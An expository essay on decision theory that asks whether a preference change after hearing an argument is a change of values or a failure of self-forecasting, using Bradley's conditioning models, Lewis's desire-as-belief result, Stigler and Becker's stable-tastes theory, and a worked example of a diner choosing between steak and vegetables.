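# Telling a change of values from a failure to foresee one's own preferences

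## The claim, its terms and an example

Preference change is a change in how a person ranks the things she might choose. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has tended to leave it out. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) describes the standard account, in which a rational agent always ranks ultimate outcomes the same way. She may change her mind about a policy or a purchase, but only because she has learned something about its consequences.

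Dietrich and List doubt that learning explains every change in preferences. They imagine a capitalist businessman who survives a plane crash and then devotes his life to charity, and they find it unsatisfactory to explain this change by information he gained from the crash. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker defended the standard account in 1977, arguing that tastes are stable. Bradley (2008) examined Becker's position in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*.

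Preferences that change in response to an argument are an awkward case for both sides. Someone might hear an argument against eating meat and order differently from then on. She may have learned no new fact about farms or food, yet she may well think the argument gave her a reason to change. One answer is that her values did not change, because she could in principle have foreseen her new preferences.

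### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning behind that answer runs as follows.

1. Hearing an argument, and finding it persuasive or not, is an event. A person can foresee it, as she can foresee rain or an illness.
2. Suppose she could work out how she would rank her options in each state that such events might leave her in. Then one function describes her. It takes an outcome together with a state and returns a number for how much she wants that outcome in that state.
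3. This function stays the same when the state changes. All that happens is that a different row of the same table applies.
4. So her values did not change. They depended on her state all along.
5. If the new ranking surprised her, she had failed to anticipate herself. The surprise showed a defect in her foresight and no change in what she valued.

Step 4 is a diagnosis and step 5 is a criticism. Someone could accept the diagnosis and still think the surprise entirely innocent.

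Steps 2 to 4 closely resemble a view that Pettigrew (2018) calls the "Unchanging Utility Solution" in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. In his introductory example, he enjoys lemon sorbet more than dark chocolate ice cream on Mondays, but enjoys the chocolate more on Fridays. On Monday a friend offers to deliver a tub on Friday. He should obviously ask for chocolate, and it would be odd to say that his values will have changed by the time it arrives. He values the pleasure of eating all week, but the flavour that gives him more of it changes, much as ten pounds might buy more than ten dollars on Monday and less on Friday. Pettigrew accepts this treatment of ice cream but denies that it works for everyone whose outlook changes. The view also has no counterpart to step 5, since in the example he already knows on Monday which flavour he will prefer on Friday.

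### Preference, utility and state

A preference is a ranking of one option over another that guides choice. There is still disagreement about what kind of thing such a ranking is. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), take preferences to be mental states that cause people to choose as they do, while many economists have used the word as shorthand for a pattern in behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still debate whether the economists' concept is the everyday mental one or a separate theoretical one.

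On either view, strict preference is asymmetric, so nobody can strictly prefer a physics course to a philosophy course and, at the same time, strictly prefer the philosophy course to the physics course. A reversal therefore makes sense only across two times or two states.

Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. When she does not know which outcome a choice will bring, she can calculate the choice's expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a university application. Suppose the chance of acceptance is 0.4, and that applying and getting in has a utility of 20, applying and being rejected has a utility of −10 because of the wasted effort, and staying at home has a utility of 0. Applying then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which is higher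 than the utility of staying at home, so the student should apply.

The scale is partly arbitrary. As Pettigrew explains, utility resembles temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same weather. If every utility is doubled and then increased by one, the new numbers still describe the same person. We can therefore say that she wants one outcome more than another, or that one gap between outcomes is twice as large as another, but not that she wants one outcome four times as much as another.

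Some preferences depend on others. A man offered a choice between two lottery tickets will not care which he gets, but if he learns that one is the winner, he will want that one badly. His preference for that ticket is a derived preference, which he holds because he prefers winning to losing and believes that this ticket wins. If he stopped believing that, he would lose his preference for the ticket but still prefer winning to losing.

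A fundamental preference is one that none of the agent's other preferences justifies or grounds. For example, a woman who prefers the smell of old books to that of an expensive perfume may be able to explain how she came to do so, perhaps through happy childhood reading. She would then be giving a cause of her preference, not naming something else she wants that the smell helps her get.

A state is a condition of the world or of the agent, and it can include which arguments she has heard. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the classic version of expected utility theory, an outcome is worth the same in every state. A state-dependent utility function is a single function that lets the worth of an outcome vary with the state. Insurance economists use such functions routinely, because money may matter more or less to a person depending on whether she is ill.

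Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through a more dramatic case, famous among decision theorists. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. If she lives, a sum of money x is worth x to him. If she dies, he will become cautious, and the same sum will be worth only the square root of x, so that 100 is worth 10. In another version, he would become an ascetic if she died and devote himself to prayer. A sum x would then be worth −x to him, so he would prefer less money to more. His ranking of sums of money if she dies is the complete reverse of his ranking if she lives, and a single function of money and states represents both rankings.

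### Ana's choice

Ana is going out to dinner. She will hear an argument about animal suffering, which may or may not persuade her, and then choose between a steak and a vegetable dish.

| State after the argument | Chance | Utility of steak | Utility of vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersuaded | 0.7 | 10 | 6 |
| Persuaded | 0.3 | 0 | 6 |

Both rows use the same scale by stipulation. Persuasion makes the steak lose its appeal but doesn't change how much the vegetables are worth to her. She will order vegetables if she is persuaded and steak otherwise.

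The table is the kind of function that step 2 describes. It does not show how the argument works on Ana, whose estimate the 0.3 is, or whether the numbers in the second row are Ana's own before dinner or only a forecast of what hers will become.

### Three ambiguities

The argument in steps depends on the meaning of "fixed" and related words. If Ana's values are fixed only when she ranks the two dishes the same way in every state, they are not fixed, since steak comes first in one row and last in the other. If they are fixed whenever a single function covers every state, then they are fixed, since nobody needs to rewrite the table after the argument. Both descriptions are correct. The problem is the move from step 3 to step 4, which requires a constant function to mean that her values are constant.

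The same kind of formal object can fit either description. Dietrich and List represent an agent by a family of rankings, one for each set of considerations that might motivate her. The family stays fixed, but they call her shift from one ranking to another a preference change.

"Could" is ambiguous in a different way. Sometimes a person can foresee her rankings. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) considers someone thinking of marrying who knows, before she chooses, that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she does not. Most people know less about their future preferences, and whether they "could" have foreseen a change depends on what one holds constant.

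We can compare the two cases while holding the evidence constant. Pettigrew has struggled for years over whether to adopt a child, and he has seen some of his friends' values change when they became parents, so he has grounds to think his own might shift in the same direction. Ana has comparable grounds if she has seen the argument work on people like her, or if she has a history of giving things up after a good lecture. Without such evidence, she could have put the chance at 0.3 only by luck.

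Another question is whether Ana could have worked out the argument herself. She may already accept every premise but never have put them together. Following an argument is often much easier than finding it, just as a student can check a solution to an equation that she would never have solved alone. In that sense, Ana had the premises she needed for a forecast but could not have made it herself.

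"In principle" could also refer to what a perfect reasoner could foresee, someone who sees at once everything that follows from what she believes. If the argument only draws out consequences of premises she accepts, she would have drawn them before the dinner, and the speaker would have nothing to add. She could have foreseen the conclusion only in the sense that she would already have reached it. Step 5 sounds much harsher on some of these readings than on others. Dietrich and List say that an agent typically is not aware of the rankings she would hold if other considerations moved her.

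The third ambiguity is in the phrase "her values in that state". The phrase may refer to a prediction of what Ana will want once the argument has persuaded her, or to what she, before dinner, wants to happen if it persuades her. The difference is easy to miss because the two often agree. For example, the man with the ice cream predicts on Monday that he will want chocolate on Friday, and on Monday he also wants to have chocolate on Friday.

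Another of Pettigrew's cases shows how a prediction of someone's later preferences can differ from their present wish about that later time. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and if he opts in now he can never reverse it. He thinks it important to give to charity and would like to opt in, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. His ranking for retirement puts his children first if it is a prediction, and charity first if it is his present wish. Both rankings are about the same money in the same years, so a table with one row for "Fernando, retired" can hold only one of them.

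Moreno takes up an example from Thomas Nagel that shows how ordinary descriptions blur the distinction. A man prefers an adventurous life to a quiet one in his youth, and the reverse in old age. This could mean that the young man wants adventure while he is young and is happy to live quietly later. It could equally mean that he wants adventure for his whole life and would be appalled by the quiet old age that awaits him.

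State-dependent utility, in the economists' sense, describes a person's present preferences, whatever he expects to become. The utilities Mr Smith assigns to outcomes in the state where his wife dies affect which bets he accepts today. Baccelli points out that the case does not depend on the passage of time, since Mr Smith could be sitting in the hospital waiting room with the operation already over and its result unknown to him. Baccelli adds that such cases require no more agreement with one's future self than ordinary cases, in which a person expects to stay the same.

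The answer also depends on what utilities are. Pettigrew distinguishes constructivists, who start from preferences and fit utilities to them, from realists, who think utilities come first and explain preferences. He grants that on the constructivist view, a person's present utilities already include whatever consideration she now gives to her later values. He adopts the realist view, on which she has different values at different times, and it is a further question how much each should count when she decides.

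### Four diagnoses

Suppose the argument persuades Ana and she orders the vegetables. A waiter who knew her habits would see only that she had changed her order. At least four explanations fit what he sees.

The change may be in Ana's beliefs. She has always preferred less suffering to more, and she used to think that cattle suffer very little. She learned from the argument that this was false. Her preference for steak was derived, like the preference for the left-hand ticket, and she lost it when she gave up a belief it depended on.

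Ana may instead have had an endorsed state-dependent value. A change is endorsed if the agent, before it happens, accepts it as a guide to what she should choose for later. If Ana thought that afternoon that she ought to have the vegetables if the argument persuaded her, then she already held the values in both rows of the table before she left the house, and she regarded persuasion much as the ice cream eater regards Friday.

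Ana may also have foreseen the change without endorsing it. Suppose she knows that a vivid speaker can talk her into almost anything. She puts the chance of this happening at 0.3, dislikes the prospect, and before dinner wants to have the steak whatever state the speech leaves her in. The 0 and the 6 in the second row then predict what she will feel, but her own numbers for that row in the afternoon are still 10 and 6. Her position is the same as Fernando's, except that she has less at stake.

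Finally, Ana may not have foreseen the change. That afternoon she would have said she was having steak, and if she had considered whether a talk might put her off it, she would have thought the idea silly. The 0.3 is then someone else's estimate, perhaps that of a friend who knows her well. This is an anticipation failure, a mismatch between the preferences she expected to have and those she came to have. It may or may not be her fault, and a new belief can cause it as easily as a new value can.

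Someone who accepts all five steps will say that the unforeseen change was really a state-dependent value Ana had failed to notice in herself. The foreseen change she rejects is harder to describe this way, because she correctly predicted what she would want and still did not want it.

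## Checking whether the change follows from what was learned

If Ana changed her order only because she learned something about cattle, then her values stayed the same. Decision theorists have modeled this possibility in detail, and their models also show what would make it false.

Suppose a steak is worth 12 to Ana if producing it involves no suffering, and 0 if it does. Before dinner she puts the probability of suffering at 5/12, so the steak's expected value is 7/12 × 12 + 5/12 × 0 = 7. The vegetables are worth 6 either way, so she leaves home planning to order steak. This agrees with the earlier table, where steak had a 0.7 chance of being worth 10 and a 0.3 chance of being worth 0, which also averages 7.

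### Bradley's three models

In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) applies to preferences the methods that philosophers use for changes of belief. He works in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, where every proposition has a probability and a desirability. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. It measures how welcome the news that the proposition is true would be. Something already certain is no news, so theorists usually give it a desirability of zero. Below, p and v are the agent's probabilities and desirabilities before the change, q and w are the agent's probabilities and desirabilities after it, and T is a proposition that is certain in any case.

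Classical conditioning is the model for an agent who becomes certain of some proposition A:

q(X) = p(X | A)

w(X) = v(X | A) = v(X & A) − v(A) + v(T)

In words, her new attitude to X is the attitude she already had to X on the supposition that A is true. Bradley imagines taking wine to a dinner party. He prefers white if his hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat, so he phones to ask and adopts the preference that goes with the answer. The formula subtracts v(A) because she has already learned A, and only what X adds to it still counts. For example, the value of the news that there will be a picnic and sunshine equals the value of the news of sunshine plus the value of the news of a picnic given that it will be sunny. Since v(A) is the same for every X, subtracting it cannot affect a ranking, and Ana's figures leave it out.

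In this model, all of the agent's attitudes conditional on A stay fixed. Bradley proves that if the agent becomes certain of A and her desires conditional on A do not change, her new attitudes must be the ones the formula gives. If Ana becomes certain that steak involves suffering, the steak's value drops to 0 and she orders the vegetables.

Most arguments leave their audience less than certain. Jeffrey conditioning handles this with a partition, a list of possibilities A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Experience changes the probabilities of the items on the list, and everything else follows:

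q(X) = Σᵢ p(X | Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

w(X) = Σᵢ v(X & Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ | X) − k, where k = Σᵢ v(Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ) − v(T)

The number k, again the same for every X, is the amount by which the world has turned out better or worse than the agent thought. In his article on Becker's thesis, Bradley says the Jeffrey conditioning model explains new preferences by new information and changes in prior beliefs, while fundamental desires stay fixed. The formula for w fits that description because its only new quantities are probabilities.

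A model of this kind can explain complete reversals. In one of Bradley's examples, he hopes that his friend will not serve lunch outside, because he suffers from hay fever. On the day, the pollen count is much lower than he expected, and he now hopes to eat outside. His dislike of pollen has not changed. Similarly, Ana ranks steak below the vegetables as soon as her probability of suffering passes 1/2, so even a mildly persuasive speaker could change her order. If the talk fails, the earlier table puts steak at 10, which means that her probability has dropped to 1/6. This is reasonable, because when a speaker who should have had a strong case gives a weak one, that is some evidence that no strong case exists. Her expected later probability is 0.7 × 1/6 + 0.3 × 1 = 5/12, which equals her present probability, as reflection principles require.

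Generalised conditioning also lets the desirabilities of the items on the list change for reasons of their own:

q(X) = Σᵢ p(X | Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

w(X) = Σᵢ [v(X & Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ | X)

The new term w(Aᵢ) is an input, and nothing requires it to come from a change in belief. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, shows what remains when beliefs do not change at all:

w(X) = v(X) + Σᵢ [w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p(Aᵢ | X)

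Ana could also end up with vegetables if the probability she assigns to suffering stayed at 5/12 but the value she places on a steak that involves suffering fell from 0 to −16.8. Steak would then be worth 7 + (−16.8 − 0) × 5/12 = 0, the same as if she had become certain of the suffering.

| Model | What may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | Prior beliefs and fundamental desires |
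| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | Fundamental desires |
| Generalised conditioning | Information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires | Desires conditional on each item in the partition |

Generalised conditioning explains the most cases because it can fit any change of mind. Grüne-Yanoff cites a result of Bradley's that for any two states of mind, before and after, there is some partition on which the second follows from the first by generalised conditioning. So no pattern of preferences could count against the model itself. Only a claim about a particular partition can be wrong, such as the claim that Ana changed her mind only about suffering.

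Grüne-Yanoff also complains that the model gives too little guidance once tastes have changed. In his example, a diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After sampling the Afghan and Chinese menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. She must now give up another of her preferences, or they will form a circle. The model permits her to move Chinese to first place or Afghan to last, keeping the other two in order, or to reverse the whole ranking. Grüne-Yanoff wants to add a principle of conservatism, under which she should change no more than she must.

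### Asking for her conditional values

Ana's value for the steak can fall to 0 by two routes, which look the same to a waiter but differ in her conditional values. These are the values she gives to the steak supposing that it involves suffering and supposing that it does not.

| | Before | After, if her belief changed | After, if her taste changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of suffering | 5/12 | 1 | 5/12 |
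| Steak without suffering | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Steak with suffering | 0 | 0 | −16.8 |
| Steak overall | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegetables | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In all three columns, she prefers the vegetables if the steak involves suffering and the steak if it does not. Only the strength of her preference differs, so the question has to elicit how strong it is on each supposition, not just which dish she would order.

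One way to do this uses chances that somebody else has fixed. Imagine that the kitchen buys from two farms, one where the cattle suffer and one where they do not, and draws tonight's steak at random. How likely must the second farm be before Ana likes the steak exactly as much as the vegetables? Before the talk the answer is 1/2, because half of 12 is 6. If only her belief about cattle changed, the answer is still 1/2. If her taste changed, she needs a chance c such that 12c − 16.8(1 − c) = 6, which makes c equal to 19/24, or about 0.79. Her own opinion about how farms usually treat cattle plays no part in the answer. (If she is now quite certain that all cattle suffer, she has to imagine the second farm contrary to what she believes. Bradley treats this as a different kind of supposing from supposing that something is in fact true, so the comparison is cleaner when she keeps a little doubt.)

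Her other preferences are evidence too. A new belief about cattle should change how much she values milk, leather shoes and anything else whose value to her depends on how cattle live. Her old conditional values determine the size of each change. If she gives up steak but buys leather as readily as before, the new belief is a poor explanation for her giving up steak, unless she thinks leather has little to do with how cattle live.

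In real cases, beliefs and tastes will often both change. Suppose Ana's probability of suffering rises to 3/4 while the value of steak with suffering falls to −4. Steak is again worth 1/4 × 12 + 3/4 × (−4) = 0. The test can show that both her belief and her taste changed, but it can't determine how much of the fall from 7 was due to each, because the answer depends on which we change first in the calculation. If we change the probability first, belief accounts for 4 of the 7 units. If we change the taste first, belief accounts for 5⅓.

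The result also depends on how finely the question divides the possibilities. "Steak with suffering" covers both mild and severe suffering. Suppose steak is worth 4.2 to Ana if the suffering is mild and −16.8 if it is severe, and that before the talk she thought one case of suffering in five was severe. The average is 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × (−16.8) = 0, the figure in the table. The speaker then convinces her that the suffering is always severe. Her probability that there is any suffering stays at 5/12, but the value of steak with suffering falls to −16.8. Someone who asked only whether there was suffering, and not how severe it was, would mistake what she learned for a change of taste.

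Bradley's theory allows for beliefs of this sort. He recalls hearing that a magpie with young in its nest may dive-bomb an intruder. This changed how he expected a magpie with young to behave, but gave him no reason to think that any particular magpie had young. He accepts that his argument for keeping conditional preferences fixed cannot by itself rule out such changes in conditional belief. A shift in Ana's conditional values is therefore evidence of a change in taste only after we have asked what beliefs might explain it. A determined defender of fixed values can always propose a finer division, but each one attributes to Ana opinions she may never have had.

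### When information causes a change without justifying it

Strohmaier and Messerli argue that new information can cause a preference change without making it a case of learning. In their example, an outgoing person loves social events but loses the taste for them after a traumatic letter reporting the death of a close friend. The information caused the change, but the old preference did not depend on a belief that the friend was alive, in the way that a preference for one lottery ticket depends on a belief that it will win. For Strohmaier and Messerli, a preference change is derived only if the information works through this kind of support. Here it does not, so a fundamental preference has changed.

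Bradley makes a similar exception in stating his models. Conditioning describes only the rational effect of the content of what someone learns, but the experience of learning it may also change beliefs and desires unrelated to that content. For example, someone can learn what too much alcohol does by drinking it, or discover a snake in the house by standing on it.

Bradley's formula for classical conditioning uses the agent's present attitude on the supposition that A is true, which can differ from the agent's forecast of what they would do if A were true. Suppose we ask the outgoing person, a year before the letter, what would happen if the friend died, and the reply is "I would stop going out". A defender of the fixed-values view could claim that this shows the new preference was there all along as a conditional one. But the reply is a forecast, like Fernando's forecast that he will put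 his children first, and when asked, the outgoing person may want to spend such a year among friends.

Suppose Ana changed her order after watching a film about a slaughterhouse. We could test whether the content persuaded her by giving the same facts in a dry report to someone with similar beliefs and conditional values. If the report has no effect, the film probably did something other than inform. The test is not conclusive, because the film may contain much that the report omits, including what suffering looks like.

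We could also see what happens when someone withdraws the evidence. Bradley notes that his form of updating is reversible as long as no possibility has dropped to probability zero. If the film convinced Ana almost completely and then turned out to be a fake, her probability of suffering should return to roughly 5/12, and steak should again be worth about 7. If she believes the film was a fake and still can't bring herself to eat the steak, her present belief no longer supports her preference. The outgoing person might likewise learn that the letter was a mistake and still find parties unappealing.

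A preference can also be both supported by a belief and a brute liking. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a citizen who prefers democracy to authoritarian rule partly because she thinks it reduces corruption, but who would prefer it even if it did not. Similarly, Ana may come to dislike steak first because of what she believes about cattle and later also for its own sake. If someone had exposed the film as a fake that same evening, she might have gone back to steak, but if they had exposed it a year later, she might not have.

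### Whether any preference survives all learning

The conditional-value test requires some of Ana's values to stay fixed while her beliefs change. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss a dispute over whether there are any preferences that learning cannot change. The economist Ken Binmore calls a preference intrinsic if, in Bradley's paraphrase, "nothing we can learn would change it". Binmore connects this with what he calls the Aesop principle, which says that preferences, beliefs and judgements about what is feasible should be independent of one another.

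Bradley doubts that people have intrinsic preferences in this sense. Most people want to be rich, attractive and healthy, but not if this would arouse so much envy that others would try to kill them. Even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on beliefs.

Binmore's side can reply by describing the options more fully. Perhaps nothing could change a preference for being rich if the description rules out murderous envy and fills in every other relevant fact. Bradley (2015) explains in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that Savage wanted the outcomes in his theory to include everything that matters to the agent, so that uncertainty about the world could not make her uncertain how good an outcome is. No further fact could then give her a reason to reverse her ranking of two outcomes, because the descriptions would already include every fact that could.

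But people hardly ever rank outcomes like that. Bradley discusses someone deciding whether to buy health insurance. The value of her income may depend on her health, and to remove that dependence she would have to specify how much help she could expect from friends and family, what services the state provides, how she would be coping psychologically, and much else. He thinks we can rarely do this.

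Preferences over complete outcomes would be intrinsic, but that helps little if nobody has such preferences. Even if someone did, only reasons would be unable to change those preferences, and a traumatic letter still could.

Strohmaier and Messerli avoid the problem by setting a weaker requirement. Their fundamental preferences need only lack support from other preferences, so learning can still change them. They argue that some such preferences must exist, because otherwise each preference would rest on another, and the chain would either go on forever, which a finite brain cannot accommodate, or circle back. They find circular justifications odd. Someone might prefer a career in philosophy to one in finance because she prefers thought to money, but she can hardly then justify preferring thought to money by her preference for a career in philosophy.

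Who is right about this matters very little in Ana's case. The test requires only that, if the talk merely informed her, it did not change how much she values steak with suffering and steak without it, even if other things she could learn would change those values.

### Arguments about values as evidence

Suppose the speaker said nothing new about cattle and instead argued that animal suffering matters morally. Ana's probability of suffering stays at 5/12, and the value of steak with suffering falls to −16.8. The table lists this as a change in taste, but only a belief may have changed, if she had always been unsure whether animal suffering matters. Suppose a steak involving suffering is worth 12 to her if the suffering doesn't matter and −16.8 if it does, and before the talk she thought the probability that it matters was 5/12 (a separate belief that happens to have the same number). The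 average is 7/12 × 12 + 5/12 × (−16.8) = 0, as in the table. Once the speaker convinces her that the suffering matters, the value becomes −16.8.

One could generalise this and say that wanting something is the same as believing that it is good. An argument about values would then be evidence like any other, and generalised conditioning would have no changes in fundamental desire to describe. In *Desire as Belief*, David Lewis (1988) argued that decision theory rules out the general thesis. He was defending a view that philosophers associate with David Hume, that beliefs and desires are distinct and no belief compels a desire by itself.

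In its simplest version, the thesis assigns everything a value of 1 if it is good and 0 if it is not. For every proposition A there is a proposition G, "A is good", and a rational agent's desire for A always equals the probability she assigns to G. The following argument against the thesis uses small numbers and takes A to be "Ana eats the vegetables".

1. According to the thesis, v(A) = p(G), and this remains true however Ana's beliefs change.
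2. The desirability of A is an average over the ways A could be true, weighted by their probabilities given A. Lewis assumes that the values of these ways, fully described, do not change when she learns something. So if A becomes more or less likely, and the probabilities given A stay the same, v(A) stays the same.
3. By the thesis, p(G) must then stay the same too. But p(G) = p(G | A) × p(A) + p(G | not-A) × p(not-A). This can remain constant while p(A) varies only if p(G | A) and p(G | not-A) are equal. Whether A is good must therefore be independent of whether A is true.
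4. Learning can destroy that independence. Let A and G each have probability 1/2 and be independent, so that the four combinations have probability 1/4 each. Ana now learns that at least one of A and G is true. This removes the combination in which both are false, and the other three have probability 1/3 each.
5. The probability of G is now 2/3. But what she learned was bound to be true if A was, so the probabilities given A have not changed, and v(A) is still 1/2. The thesis requires it to be 2/3.

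The contradiction disappears only in trivial cases, where Ana is already certain that A is true, or certain whether A is good if it is true. Lewis simplified the proof in a second paper in 1996.

Lewis's argument shows that, given his assumptions, desire and belief in goodness cannot be equal for every proposition and in every state of belief. This is a strong result, but the thesis it refutes is very strong, and people's desires may still depend on what they believe about morality. The result doesn't rule out Ana's moral uncertainty, because her numbers involve fixed values conditional on a moral proposition, which Jeffrey's theory allows.

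We can use the conditional-value test to check whether Ana's change follows from what she learned. Before the talk, we could ask her how much she would want a steak that involved suffering, supposing that animal suffering matters morally. If her answer corresponds to −16.8, then the argument affected her as evidence does. If she would have wanted the steak just as much and felt a little guilty, then coming to believe the speaker's conclusion cannot explain her order. She might even have lost her taste for steak first, during the talk, and then found it easy to agree that eating it was wrong.

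Philosophers who want to keep a general link between desire and belief have replied to Lewis in several ways. Huw Price's *Defending Desire-as-Belief* (1989) proposes that the desire for A should equal the probability that A is good given that A is true. In the example above, that probability is 1/2 both before and after Ana learns that A or G is true, so it still matches v(A). Under the amended thesis, arguments about goodness can still work as evidence. The thesis keeps fixed how much Ana wants each complete way the world could be, when the description of it includes the facts about what is good.

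In *Desire-as-Belief Revisited*, Richard Bradley and Christian List (2009) distinguished evaluative propositions such as G from non-evaluative ones such as A. They showed that the thesis conflicts with Lewis's assumption only when the two kinds are correlated in certain ways, and argued that the assumption is implausible in exactly those cases. Suppose Ana trusts her own judgement at restaurants, so she takes her eating the vegetables as a sign that eating them is good. She should become more confident that it is good when she learns that she will eat them. Someone who thinks that desire follows belief in goodness will expect her desire to eat them to grow, and will see no reason to insist that it stays the same.

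The assumption also faces a more technical objection. On Bradley's definition of conditional desirability, v(A | A) = v(T), so once A is certain its desirability falls to that of no news at all. On a rival definition, which Jeffrey used, the desirability of X given A is that of X and A together, so A keeps its value when the agent learns that it is true. Bradley and Orri Stefánsson (2016) argued in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* that Lewis's assumption is inconsistent with the standard form of the theory he was using. This did not rescue the simple thesis, because they also refuted every version with only two levels of goodness without using the assumption. Versions with many levels are consistent, provided that the content of propositions about value is not fixed.

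Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, had already explored one way that content could vary. The word "here" refers to different places depending on where the speaker is, and "good" might likewise refer to different things depending on the agent's state of mind. The G whose probability rises to 2/3 in step 5 would then not be the proposition that Ana's desire has to match after she learns something, so the contradiction would not arise. Their reply keeps the link between desire and belief by letting what counts as good vary with the agent's state, much as the argument for fixed values lets what Ana wants vary with hers.

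## Rewriting the change as one fixed function of states

Even if no new belief explains why Ana ordered the vegetables, a single function still covers both rows of her table, but one would cover anyone's.

Take any sequence of utility functions u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, one for each time at which we might ask a person what she wants. Define a new function by

U(x, t) = uₜ(x)

U assigns outcome x at time t the value that her function at time t gives it. The same construction works with states in place of times. U never changes, because it already contains every function she will ever have.

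This works whatever the functions are like and whatever causes one to follow another. If a man's taste in breakfast changes every morning with the roll of a die, seven mornings give seven functions, and U lists them all. If a blow to the head turns a pacifist into an enthusiast for war, U has one row for before the blow and one for after it. U stays the same while the person's preferences change, just as a function that gives a car's position at every moment of a journey stays the same while the car moves.

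We can also recover the sequence from U by fixing t at each time in turn. The two descriptions contain the same information, so any behaviour that fits one fits the other. The rewriting works for every possible person, including any whose values change, so its success with Ana is no evidence that her values stayed the same.

### Restrictions that would make the claim testable

The claim has content only if some pattern of choices would count against it. Suppose Ana goes out on ten evenings and chooses between steak and vegetables each time. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of orders. If every evening is a separate state, U can fit all of them. If the only states are unpersuaded and persuaded, each occurs at least once, and we know her state before she orders, U can fit only four: always steak, always vegetables, steak only when unpersuaded, and steak only when persuaded.

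We have to define the states before we see what Ana orders, even if there are only a few. If we assign evenings to states afterwards, we can say she was persuaded whenever she ordered vegetables, and that function will fit any sequence of orders.

We also have to keep using the same function. After one evening in each state we know her ranking in both, and U then implies what she will order on the other eight evenings. If she orders steak on one unpersuaded evening and vegetables on a later one, U was wrong. A defender might add a third state for evenings when she has a cold, but he should then be willing to predict what she will order the next time she has one.

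Even a function that passes these tests shows only that Ana's choices vary with her state in a regular way. Suppose a pill made everyone who took it hate steak for a day. We could predict people's orders perfectly from two states named in advance, on the pill and off it, and still ask whether the pill changed what they valued.

### Stable tastes in economics

The best-known attempt to explain behaviour with fixed tastes is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). The title is the old maxim that there is no arguing about tastes. Stigler and Becker take it to mean that tastes hardly change and hardly differ between people, so arguing about them would be like arguing about the Rocky Mountains. People usually take it to mean that a dispute should stop once it comes down to a difference in taste.

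They did not think logic could prove this and proposed to judge it by its results instead. They admitted that anyone could easily name behaviour they had not explained. An economist who attributes a change in behaviour to taste stops there and leaves the rest to psychologists, whereas one who assumes stable tastes has to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes.

Stigler and Becker's main device is to separate what people buy from what they want. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks may depend on whether she wants warmth or shelter. Stigler and Becker call the things people ultimately want "commodities". A household produces them from market goods, time and skill, and its utility depends only on how much of each commodity it has. Commodities have no market price, but each has a shadow price, which is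 the household's cost of producing one more unit. When a shadow price changes, people may buy quite different things even though their utility function is the same.

Addiction looks like a clear case of changing tastes. The economist Alfred Marshall had written that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. For Stigler and Becker the commodity is music appreciation, which a listener produces from her time and from "consumption capital", a stock of skill that grows with education and past listening. Suppose her time is worth £20 an hour. At first she needs ten hours to produce a unit of appreciation, so a unit costs her £200. After some years of concerts she needs only five hours, and a unit costs £100. She now consumes more appreciation because it is cheaper, and her taste for it is what it always was. (The true cost is lower still while she is young,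 since each unit also adds to skill she will use later. This saving shrinks towards zero as she has fewer years left.)

Whether she spends more time listening depends on how strongly she responds to each unit taking less time. If she goes from one unit to three, her hours rise from ten to fifteen. If she goes only to one and a half, they fall to seven and a half.

With heroin, the commodity is euphoria, and past use reduces the capital that helps produce it. Suppose a user needs one dose per unit of euphoria at first and two doses later. If the higher cost makes him cut down from ten units to four, his doses fall from ten to eight. If he cuts down only to eight units, his doses rise to sixteen, and he takes more and more of the drug for less and less euphoria. Stigler and Becker conclude that demand that responds little to price causes addiction, whereas most people would call such demand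 an effect of addiction.

Their user can foresee all this. They say that some people may take no heroin only because they anticipate what it would do to them, and that someone who accurately anticipates the harm and takes heroin anyway would be worse off if others prevented him. So the model fits the claim that a person whose preferences depend on her state could have worked out what she would later want. But they assume this foresight and give no evidence that users have it.

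Fashion seems even harder to reconcile with stable tastes. Stigler and Becker treat social distinction as the commodity and write it as R = D + h, where D comes from a person's social surroundings and h from his own efforts. If D is 80 and h is 20, a person who becomes richer and wants 10 per cent more distinction has to raise h from 20 to 30, because his surroundings will not supply the extra. This 50 per cent increase in his own contribution fits the common view that fashion is a luxury. If his neighbours then buy the new style of coat, D falls, and he may need one too just to keep the distinction he had. Since distinction depends on being seen to keep up, the theory also implies that fashion will concentrate on things that are visible and do not last long. For example, people do not care whether car pistons are fashionable, and there is more fashion in furniture than in housing.

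In each case Stigler and Becker keep tastes fixed by adding something else. For addiction, they add a stock of capital that nobody observes directly. Listening to music increases this stock, and using heroin reduces it. For fashion, they add a desire for distinction and assume that one person's gain in distinction is largely someone else's loss.

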